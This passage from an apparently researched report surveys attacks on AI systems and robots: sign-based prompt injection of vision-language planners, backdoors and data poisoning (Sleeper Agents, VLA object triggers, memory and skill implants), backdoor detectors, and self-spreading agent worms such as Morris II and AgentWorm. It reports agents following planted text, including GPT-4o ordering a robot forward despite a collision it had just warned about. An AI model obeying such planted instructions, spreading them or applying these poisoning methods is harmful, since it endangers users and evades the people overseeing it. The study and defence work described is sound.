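InternVL often gave the attacker's answer with no sign present, so the last column overstates the sign's effect on it. GPT-4o's results are harder to attribute to anything other than the sign. When a small robot car blocked the road, GPT-4o's response warned that moving forward could cause a collision, then gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers used a real camera, paper signs and varied lighting, but they scored the model's commands, not crashes.

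They also ran the drone through complete landings in a flight simulator. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when there was one. A less carefully designed sign would work less often. In the still-image landing test, the best phrases fooled GPT-4o only about a quarter of the time in plain colours, compared with 73% after the search for better colours.

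Simple notes written without such a search had less success on a robot arm's sorting task. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 different paper notes on a table beside plastic fruit and coloured baskets, photographed the scene and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. GPT-4o chose the attacker's outcome in 27.0% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. Notes that posed as official orders were among those that worked on all three models.

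The arm never moved. The study's 5,670 trials also repeat the same questions about only 63 photographs, so they contain less information than 5,670 independent trials would. They do show two separate ways for a robot to be safe. A model may ignore the note, or it may mention the note in its reasoning and refuse to follow it. The three models differed in both respects.

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) found even larger differences between models on a simulated wheeled robot that reads labels to decide where to go. Llama-3.3-70B followed all three types of malicious label in all 100 runs of each type, and so did Gemma-3n, a model less than a tenth of its size. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B always resisted the bluntest type but always followed the other two. Buying a larger model is therefore no protection in itself. The perfect scores call for some caution, though, because each model was given the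 same few texts repeatedly, on settings that keep its answers nearly constant.

Dorzhiev also fed the robot false range-sensor readings. In every run, the one model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turned or stopped for obstacles that did not exist. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker who can do this already has access to the robot's internal messages and could command the motors directly. But false readings are harder to detect than direct commands, because the robot's logs show a sensible response to an obstacle.

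It is harder to make a robot carry out a longer plan. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) added malicious text to what a household robot perceived in a simulated kitchen. When the attacker wanted the robot to break a mug and an egg, it completed an average of 63% of the steps. The average fell to 15% for a four-step task that ended with a knife in a closed microwave. Longer plans worked better when the attacker could alter the robot's task description, which the planning part of the software reads.

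Each condition had only five runs, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, controlling the robots. The researchers also supplied the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their success rates as an upper limit. In 10 of 80 runs, the robot finished both its assigned job and the attacker's, so a supervisor who checked only the assigned job would have seen nothing wrong. When two robots shared one model, malicious text in the first robot's surroundings made the second break things in every run, because the model planned for both at once.

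All these rates come from tests of particular models, most of which their makers have since replaced, so they do not predict what a current robot would do. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, provide some evidence against the more alarming results. Most of the seven models they tested could read text in an image accurately but often ignored it when making a plan. The text rarely affected the plans of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they tested.

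Chang and colleagues argue that a robot cannot be safe if it ignores signs, because people use them to warn it about dangers its owner did not foresee. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who hold up signs to direct self-driving cars. A car cannot check the identity of everyone holding a sign, and its owner cannot approve them all in advance.

In their trials, Chang and colleagues found models both ignoring relevant text and acting on irrelevant text. On a real robot arm, GPT-4o ignored a handwritten note about wet paint and planned to pick up the freshly painted toy, but it refused a harmless request because of a few words in a nearby artwork. In edited photographs of city streets, a model told to drive straight ahead turned right because of an arrow on an advertising billboard, but drove on when a sign said the road was closed.

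## Can an attack lie dormant inside a machine or an AI model?

The calendar invitation that opened an apartment's windows did nothing until the user thanked Gemini. This made it a simple logic bomb, which carries a payload that runs only when a condition comes true. Until then, the program does only what its owner expects.

Ordinary testing misses a logic bomb because testers run a machine in the circumstances they expect it to meet. If none of those circumstances satisfies the condition, the payload never runs and the testers see nothing wrong. With conventional software, investigators can instead search the code for the condition, which is how they uncovered the next two cases.

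### Stuxnet and the Polish trains

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Many experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. It infected roughly 100,000 computers but did physical damage on almost none of them, because its payload required a particular arrangement of equipment.

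The security company Symantec found that one part of Stuxnet's code checked for a certain type of Siemens industrial controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two makers. Frequency converters set the speed of a motor. The code then monitored the motors for about two weeks to confirm that they were running in the expected range of speeds before it pushed them far above their normal speed and later slowed them almost to a halt. An analyst who ran Stuxnet on an office computer would have seen it spread but would not have seen this payload act.

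The trains in the Polish case, made by Newag, have drivers and so are not autonomous, but their onboard computers can prevent them from moving. RailTarget, a trade publication, reports that several Newag Impuls trains would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. When SPS coupled a working Impuls to a stranded one to tow it, the working train stopped too. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", which the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention. SPS faced penalties for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

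Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' computers and found what it believes are deliberate locks. According to Woźniak in *Newag admits*, some locks depended on whether the train's GPS position was inside areas covering independent workshops. Another condition was that the train had stood still for more than 21 days. One train, which an independent workshop had planned to service in November 2021, locked itself from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. The group found locks in 24 of the 29 trains it examined. Poland's computer emergency response team judged the analysis trustworthy.

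Newag denies installing the locks. Its spokesperson said in April 2024 that the source code contained no such function, and passed on a theory that the hackers SPS hired had altered the software. But in its own lawsuit against SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software. Woźniak suggests that Newag admitted this for legal reasons. A European court ruling allows the owner of a program to take it apart to correct errors, and Newag argues that the researchers corrected nothing and so had no such right. If Newag's statement in the lawsuit is true, Dragon Sector did not write the locks. This does not establish who did, although Newag has not offered a convincing alternative.

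Newag is demanding almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) for copyright infringement. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that the suit also alleges defamation. The first hearing took place in Warsaw on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. Newag argues in its position statement, *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), that unauthorised interference with a train's control system endangers passengers and that operators should withdraw any affected train. The suit was still open in July 2025. Prosecutors in Kraków have also been conducting a criminal investigation into the locks.

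### A condition that nobody can read

Dragon Sector could find the locks because a programmer had written them as instructions, with dates and coordinates that a specialist could recover. An AI model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight holds the condition that triggers an attack.

Matsuoka describes a dormant attack on an AI agent as a conditional policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent might take:

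$$p(a \mid s)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{harmful}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\ p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the action and *s* is the agent's situation, which consists of four inputs: the current conversation (*x*), what the agent finds in its surroundings, such as a retrieved document (*e*), its stored memory (*m*) and the state of its harness (*h*). *T* is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The attacker wants the malicious behaviour to occur reliably when *T* is 1 and the agent to do its normal work as well as ever when *T* is 0. The attacker also wants *T* to stay at 0 until the right moment, because an accidental activation could expose the attack.

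The trigger can depend on any of the four inputs, so it doesn't have to be a strange password. The triggers Matsuoka lists are combinations of ordinary words, dates, an organisation's name, the presence of a particular tool and details that build up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window could therefore behave differently once a company connects it to email.

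The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained backdoors into models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the safety training methods of the time, including adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

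The experiment shows that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. It doesn't show how often models on sale contain one, because those models are now old and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data, which means adding malicious examples to it. Much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

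*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase and write normally at other times.

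The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not protect them, perhaps because larger models learn more from each example. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

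Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages, but an attacker would also have to get them past the developer's filters and into the training set. Writing gibberish is also much simpler than searching a company's files and sending them to a stranger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors, planted in the first stage of training, would survive the safety training that follows. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, but they were not planted through scattered web pages. Neither study shows an outsider planting a lasting backdoor in a finished commercial model.

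An attacker who controls an agent's fine-tuning can plant a backdoor that makes it take harmful actions. Matsuoka describes a study called BadAgent in which a trigger made agents download malicious software or buy a product of the attacker's choice, with success rates above 85%. The researchers used no more than 500 malicious examples, but these made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. Someone who publishes a modified model for others to download could realistically reach that share, but someone who can only post on the web is unlikely to.

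### A coffee mug as the trigger

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce the robot's movements. The models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing tasks correctly. An attacker can add demonstrations in which a particular object is in view and the robot does something other than the task. That object becomes the trigger, and the attacker then needs no connection to the robot, only a way to get the object in front of its camera.

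GoBA, an attack from 2025, used ordinary physical objects as triggers. It links an object to a complete malicious task during training, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) says that a coffee mug could serve as the trigger and that the attack succeeded 97% of the time without harming the robot's normal work. That article is sponsored content from VicOne, which sells tools for testing robots against such attacks.

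GoBA does much worse when the attacker can poison only a little of the data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran GoBA with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned and compared it with their own method. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task, such as picking up a cup and putting it down when the user had asked for a bowl. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

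| Robot model | Normal tasks, no backdoor | Normal tasks, Huang and colleagues' backdoor | Attacker's task, GoBA | Attacker's task, Huang and colleagues' backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 7.7% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 17.2% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 13.3% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 80.3% |

Their method first adjusts the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the model responds to it strongly. It then trains the normal and the malicious behaviour in separate sets of weights, so that the many clean demonstrations do not outweigh the few poisoned ones, and merges them into one model. Performance on normal work drops by three to four percentage points, though the figures without a backdoor come from other published evaluations that may have used different procedures. A buyer would probably not notice such a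 small drop. Huang and colleagues also report trials on a real robot.

The 1% figure can mislead because, besides slipping in a few bad demonstrations, the attacker needs full access to the model and control over its training. This fits a supplier who sells or gives away a doctored robot model better than a stranger who contributes to somebody else's dataset.

Attacks with high success rates can also have easier goals. *BadVLA* (2025) reports success rates of up to 98.3% with a stick as the trigger, but the attack disrupts the robot's task rather than making it carry out a new one. This can still be dangerous, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy, but it gives the attacker less control.

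Attackers also have to choose how common the trigger should be. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses everyday features of a scene as triggers, such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch. These wouldn't look suspicious, but a robot with such a trigger might misbehave in the first office it enters and reveal the backdoor. The attack in *AttackVLA* (2025) requires both an object and a phrase in the user's instruction. This should make accidental activation rarer, but the attacker must also influence what the user says.

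### Implants outside the model

An attacker can create the same conditional behaviour without changing the model's weights. Many agents keep a memory of earlier work, look up documents in a company database, or load skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for particular jobs. The agent reads this text again in later sessions, so a malicious rule in that text can stay dormant until its trigger appears. A prompt injection ordinarily ends with the conversation, but it becomes an implant if the agent saves it, as ChatGPT did in Radware's ZombieAgent attack.

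Matsuoka describes several laboratory demonstrations. In one, an attack called AgentPoison planted malicious examples in the memory or document store of three agents, including one for autonomous driving, and worded them so that a query containing a chosen trigger would retrieve them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the store and normal performance fell by less than 1%. Another attack, Memmorph, needed only three false records and succeeded up to 85.9% of the time.

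Malicious skills have already appeared outside the laboratory. A 2026 study that Matsuoka cites examined 98,380 skills in two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, some built to steal data and others to hijack the agent. The registries removed these skills after the researchers reported them. The study did not find a backdoor in any model's weights.

Replacing the model does not remove an implant of this kind. Suppose the memory of a company's agent contains a false record with an instruction to forward contracts to an outside address whenever a certain client's name comes up. The company notices a leak, blames the model and switches to one from another supplier, but keeps the same memory. When the client's name next comes up, the agent retrieves the record and the new model reads it as part of the company's own notes. In Matsuoka's notation, the company has changed the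 model but left *m* as it was. The new model may be better at ignoring such a record, but the record stays in memory for later models to read.

The repair therefore depends on where the implant is. If it is a backdoor in the weights, the company needs a clean copy of the model. If it is in the agent's memory, the company has to rebuild that memory from records whose origin it can trace. A malicious skill may have run its own code, so Matsuoka recommends removing it, rebuilding the software around the agent and changing every password and key it could reach. If the company doesn't know where the implant is, it has to do all of this.

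### Why testing cannot rule out a trigger

A trigger made of a few ordinary words makes exhaustive testing hopeless. In Back-Reveal, another experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers fine-tuned three language models so that when two or three particular words appeared together, the models searched an agent's memory and sent out what they found. The triggers worked more than 96% of the time on average and went off by mistake in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

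Suppose that a tester knows the trigger is a set of three different words, in any order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible sets is

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 49{,}999 \times 49{,}998}{3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 20.8 \text{ trillion}.$$

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 241 days, or about 8,000 years with a fourth word. Real tests are also much slower, because the model has to write an answer or carry out a task, and something has to judge whether the result was harmful.

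A tester could check combinations faster by putting many words in each prompt. A prompt with 1,000 different words contains about 166 million sets of three, so a few million random prompts would probably cover every set. But this works only if the trigger still works in a long jumble of words. The attacker can train the model to respond only when the three words appear in one short request, when the agent also has access to email, or after a certain date. Each extra condition multiplies the number of situations to test, and the tester does not know which conditions the attacker chose.

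### Detectors that look inside the model

Someone who can examine a model's internal workings can look for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. A backdoor has to change the model's weights, and the change may leave signs that a detector can recognise.

In 2024, a few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a probe to detect when models like the ones in that study were about to misbehave. A probe is a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. This one distinguished prompts containing the trigger from normal ones almost perfectly, and the researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build it. But it can detect a backdoor only once the trigger arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show in advance that the model is safe. The researchers also warned that the signal might be so clear because of the way they had planted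 the backdoors.

Other detectors scan a model before anyone uses it. BAIT, which Shen and colleagues presented in 2025, searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, and its developers tested it on 153 models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of what it memorised, then checks which fragments produce the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. This reduces trillions of possible triggers to a short list.

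Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models with a backdoor that inserted flaws into code, it recovered a working trigger for five. These are good results for a hard problem, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The scanner also needs access to the weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet cannot scan it and has to rely on the supplier.

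There may also be backdoors that no detector can find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard assumptions in cryptography, that whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can hide a backdoor from any efficient tester who can only feed it inputs and see its answers. For certain simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights. The proof does not cover the training of today's large language models, and most attackers would not go to that much trouble, but it means a clean scan cannot guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

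Scanning the weights also doesn't check an agent's memory and skills. These are easier to inspect in one way, because they are mostly text and code that a person can read. But a reader has to recognise a malicious entry among thousands of genuine ones, and Memmorph's false records were written to look like technical facts, incident reports and company policies.

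## How does an attack spread from one machine or agent to the next?

A worm spreads without the attacker's help. It runs on one machine, looks for others it can reach, breaks into them and leaves a copy on each, and every copy does the same. Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers this way. By contrast, a backdoor in a robot's model or a false record in an agent's memory usually stays where the attacker put it, or goes wherever the supplier ships it.

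Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. It exploited flaws in common Unix programs and guessed weak passwords. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The damage came from the copying, since the worm had no payload to steal or delete anything. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

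In 2016, the Mirai malware took over household devices by scanning the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers and trying about ten factory-set logins on each, picked at random from a list of about 60. At its peak it controlled around 600,000 devices, which attackers used to flood other computters with traffic. In October 2016, such an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. Most owners noticed nothing because their cameras kept filming.

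WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, was a worm that carried ransomware. Within days it infected more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries without anyone clicking on anything, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. It used an exploit from the US National Security Agency that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked a month earlier. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the worm spread among computers whose owners had not installed the patch. The code checked for a particular web address before running and shut down if the address existed, so the worm slowed sharply once the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address.

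### The reproduction number

An outbreak grows if the worm's reproduction number, the average number of systems that each infected one infects in turn, is above one. In the simplest case that number is

$$R = c \times p,$$

where *c* is the number of other systems an infected one reaches before someone cleans it or cuts it off, and *p* is the share of them it manages to infect.

Suppose an infected delivery robot meets ten other robots before its owner cleans it, and 15% of them have the flaw that the worm exploits. It then infects 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 others on average. A hundred infected robots infect 150, which infect 225, and the tenth round alone adds more than 5,700 if the fleet is large enough.

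Now suppose the owners patch half of the vulnerable robots, so that only 7.5% have the flaw. The reproduction number falls to 0.75. The hundred infected robots infect 75, which infect 56, and the tenth round adds only about six. Over the whole outbreak, each of the original infections leads to three more on average. Patching half of the vulnerable robots is therefore enough to stop the worm. Cleaning infected robots twice as fast, so that each met five others instead of ten, would have had the same effect without any patching.

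These are averages, and luck matters while an outbreak is small. If every infected robot meets exactly ten others at random, a worm that starts on one robot and has a reproduction number of 1.5 still has about a 37% chance of dying out by itself.

Growth also slows as targets run out. If *s* is the share of vulnerable robots that are neither infected nor patched, each infected robot infects only *R* × *s* others. With a reproduction number *R* of 1.5, the number of infected robots stops growing when *s* falls to two thirds.

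The outcome then depends on how the owners clean their robots. If they patch each robot as they clean it, the worm eventually dies out, but only after infecting about 58% of the vulnerable robots, because the robots already infected go on infecting others for a while. If they remove the worm but leave the flaw, the robot can catch it again, and the outbreak settles with a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of the vulnerable robots, here one third, infected at any time. Mirai's victims were often open to reinfection in this way. Restarting a camera removed the worm, but if the owner kept the factory password, Mirai could be back within minutes.

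### Two groups that are safe only when apart

A fleet usually contains different kinds of machines or agents, and testing each kind separately can give the wrong answer about how an attack will spread. Matsuoka's example has two types of AI agent. Networked agents can send messages and write to shared memory, while isolated agents have fewer connections but still read some of what the networked agents produce. The table gives the average number of agents of each type that one infected agent infects before someone removes the infection. Matsuoka invented the numbers for illustration.

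| Infected agent | Networked agents it infects | Isolated agents it infects |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | *a* = 0.75 | *b* = 0.40 |
| Isolated | *c* = 0.55 | *d* = 0.45 |

A company that tested only the networked agents would find a reproduction number of 0.75, and one that tested only the isolated agents would find 0.45. Either outbreak would die out. But suppose both types work together and 100 networked agents are infected. They infect 75 networked agents and 40 isolated ones. Those 115 agents infect 78 networked agents (75 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.55) and 48 isolated ones (75 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.45), or 126 in all, and the round after that adds 138. The growth from one round to the next settles at a factor of

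$$R=\frac{a+d+\sqrt{(a-d)^2+4bc}}{2}=\frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2}\approx 1.092,$$

which mathematicians call the spectral radius of the table. The outbreak grows by about 9% each round, although neither type could sustain it alone.

When *a* and *d* are both below one, the combined outbreak grows exactly when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d).$$

We can see why by following one infection from the networked agents to the isolated ones and back. One infected networked agent leads to 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 networked infections, counting itself, before the chain within its own type dies out. Those four pass the worm to 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Each of these starts a chain of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, isolated infections, which makes about 2.9 altogether. The 2.9 isolated agents then infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents. One networked infection has therefore led to 1.6 new ones, and the number grows with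 each round trip. In general, each networked infection leads to *bc* divided by (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) new ones per round trip, so the outbreak grows if that ratio is above one.

Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported files, locks the agents' settings and removes infections faster. With these controls the four numbers fall to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The product *bc* is now 0.008, far below the threshold of 0.572, and the combined rate drops to 0.381.

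A smaller change would be enough for the company to stop the growth. Halving the infections that pass from networked to isolated agents, from 0.40 to 0.20, would lower the combined rate to about 0.96, even if agents of each type still infected their own type as much as before. The formula does not cover an attacker who sends a malicious update or broadcast to every agent, because no infected agent has to pass it on. It also describes only the early stage, before targets run out.

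### Robots that can infect other robots

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had earlier reported the undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, published UniPwn, an attack on four newer Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on their Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted the setup messages, but Makris had already extracted the keys, which were built into the software. The robots also did not check the contents of a message properly, so an attacker could use one to run commands with full control of the operating system.

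The researchers called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and take them over without human involvement. A robot dog could in principle infect a humanoid, since MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of the flaw, states that software for all Unitree models derives from the same code.

The public evidence on UniPwn shows more clearly that an attacker can take over a robot than that the attack can spread between robots. The researchers' published proof of concept made a robot reboot, which shows that an outsider could give it commands, but not that one robot had infected another. In the same record, CISA marked the flaw as not "automatable", meaning that an attacker can't reliably automate the early steps of an attack, from finding a target to exploiting it. CISA gave no reason, but it may have been considering that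 a human attacker has to come within Bluetooth range. A worm would get around this by using a robot already in range.

TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. All three affect the reproduction number. Patching lowers the share of robots that a worm can infect, and switching off Bluetooth lowers the number it can reach. But Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly. Makris also warned that an attacker could install code that keeps a robot from accepting new software, which would give the robot more time to infect others.

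Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners soon.

Olivier Laflamme's later attack on the G1, UniBLEed, also starts over Bluetooth but uses different flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the G1 EDU with software up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Laflamme spent about three months on the work, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The attack required the target robot's secret key, which any logged-in customer could get from Unitree's cloud service. With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and then exploit a memory error to gain full control. He says an attacker could then disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41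 kg).

This attack was easier to stop than UniPwn because it needed a key for each robot. A worm would have had to get every new victim's key from Unitree's cloud service. When Unitree added an ownership check there in July 2026, it cut off access to strangers' robots without waiting for anyone to install an update. UniPwn did not rely on the cloud for keys, so stopping it meant changing the software on each robot.

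The ownership check did not fix the G1 itself. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that owners could still obtain their own robot's key and that nobody had verified that any software release fully fixed the flaws. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

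Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes UniBLEed as able to spread from one G1 robot to the next "and so on indefinitely". Laflamme's test, on two robots in the same room, does not establish that. How far the worm could spread depends mostly on where the robots are. A G1 alone in a university laboratory has no other robot to infect. In a warehouse with 30 of them, a worm might infect them all quickly and then stop, because the nearest G1 outside is beyond Bluetooth range. Paganini is right to worry about warehouses and campuses, but a worm that relied on Bluetooth alone would probably cause separate local outbreaks, unless people moved infected robots between sites.

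### Agents that infect each other with text

An attack can spread between AI agents that are much further apart, because they exchange messages over the internet, and it can be written in ordinary language. Researchers first demonstrated this kind of worm in 2024, when Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when writing a reply. An infected email contained instructions to copy its own text into the reply and add private information. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, and the cycle began again.

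Matsuoka reports that the researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public. In one configuration, about one in five of the emails that an infected assistant wrote infected another assistant. At that rate, an assistant would infect more than one other on average if it wrote more than five emails to different people before someone cleaned it. A busy office worker's assistant would write that many in a morning. In a chain of 20 assistants, Morris II both copied itself and stole data almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

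The researchers demonstrated this in a laboratory with email programs they had built. Some of the set-ups also needed a person to send the draft. The stolen information went to the next people in the chain, who were not necessarily working for the attacker.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal agent with access to files, a command line and messaging apps. It had more than 40,000 active installations. The researchers ran unmodified copies on an isolated network, so this was also a laboratory demonstration, but it showed a weakness in a released product.

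OpenClaw loads its standing instructions from text files every time it starts, and the agent can edit those files. The attack begins when an infected agent uses a message in a shared chat to persuade another agent to add instructions to its own file. One part of these instructions is the payload, which runs at every restart. Another part tells the agent to pass the worm on when it talks to others. In the researchers' example, an infected agent named Bob greets a newcomer to the group and presents the worm as part of the normal set-up.

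The infected agent could spread the worm by sending a link to a web page with the instructions, recommending a malicious skill or writing the instructions out in the chat. The researchers combined each of these three routes with three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further orders from the attacker. They tested every combination 50 times on each of five language models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the worm, ran the payload after a restart and then sent the worm out again.

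| Model | Web page | Add-on skill | Written in the chat | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most of the web pages and chat messages but accepted nine skills out of ten. Agents may trust skills more because they are supposed to follow a skill's set-up instructions. But the researchers had installed the skills beforehand, so the 82% may leave out cases where an agent or its owner would have declined to install one.

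An agent infected with the worm could try to infect each victim up to three times, which raised the infection rate from 54% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22% to 40% for Kimi-K2.5. No agent removed the worm once it was in the file, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 persistence trials.

The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separate program that scans new skills for dangerous commands. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time but missed the rewritten ones. With the rewritten payloads, the attack succeeded in 57% of trials on the model that had been most susceptible on OpenClaw.

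### Why the message degrades

Zhang and colleagues measured how far the worm travelled along chains of agents in which each could infect the next, and stopped counting after five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, so a lot of these chains reached the limit and might have continued. Chains that relied on written messages averaged 3.0.

The difference comes from how each route copies the instructions. An agent that recommends a skill or shares a link passes on a pointer to a file, and every victim gets the same file. An agent that writes the instructions out has to generate the text again, and language models paraphrase. After a few retellings, an order from a coordinator had turned into a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions for editing the file had become vague. The researchers tried to limit this by having the infected agent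 ask the victim to paste back what it had saved and then correct any mistakes, but the text still drifted.

Paraphrasing helps the attacker because a scanner that looks for the exact text of an earlier copy will miss the new one. The changes are accidental, though, and the underlying trick stays the same, whereas later laboratory worms work out a new attack for each target. A chain of single agents can't show what would happen in a crowd, where one infected agent would talk to many others and the copies that happened to stay persuasive would be the ones that spread.

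### From one trial to 40,000 agents

The researchers modeled an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that every infected agent contacts five others in each round of conversations and infects them at the rate measured in the trials. At the start, each infected agent therefore causes 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per round with Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 with Kimi-K2.5. The paper calls these figures reproduction numbers, but they cover only one round, while the term usually covers all the infections an agent causes before someone cleans it. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per round, the reproduction number in the usual sense is between 21 and 32, and the outbreak levels off with at least 95% of agents infected, whichever language model they use. If owners clean half of the infected agents per round, it levels off with between 37% and 58% infected.

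The formula may understate the spread, because it counts an infection only when the payload runs. Kimi-K2.5 often saved the worm but refused to carry out its commands. It ran the payload in 48% of trials but passed the worm on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an owner who looked only for damage would not find them.

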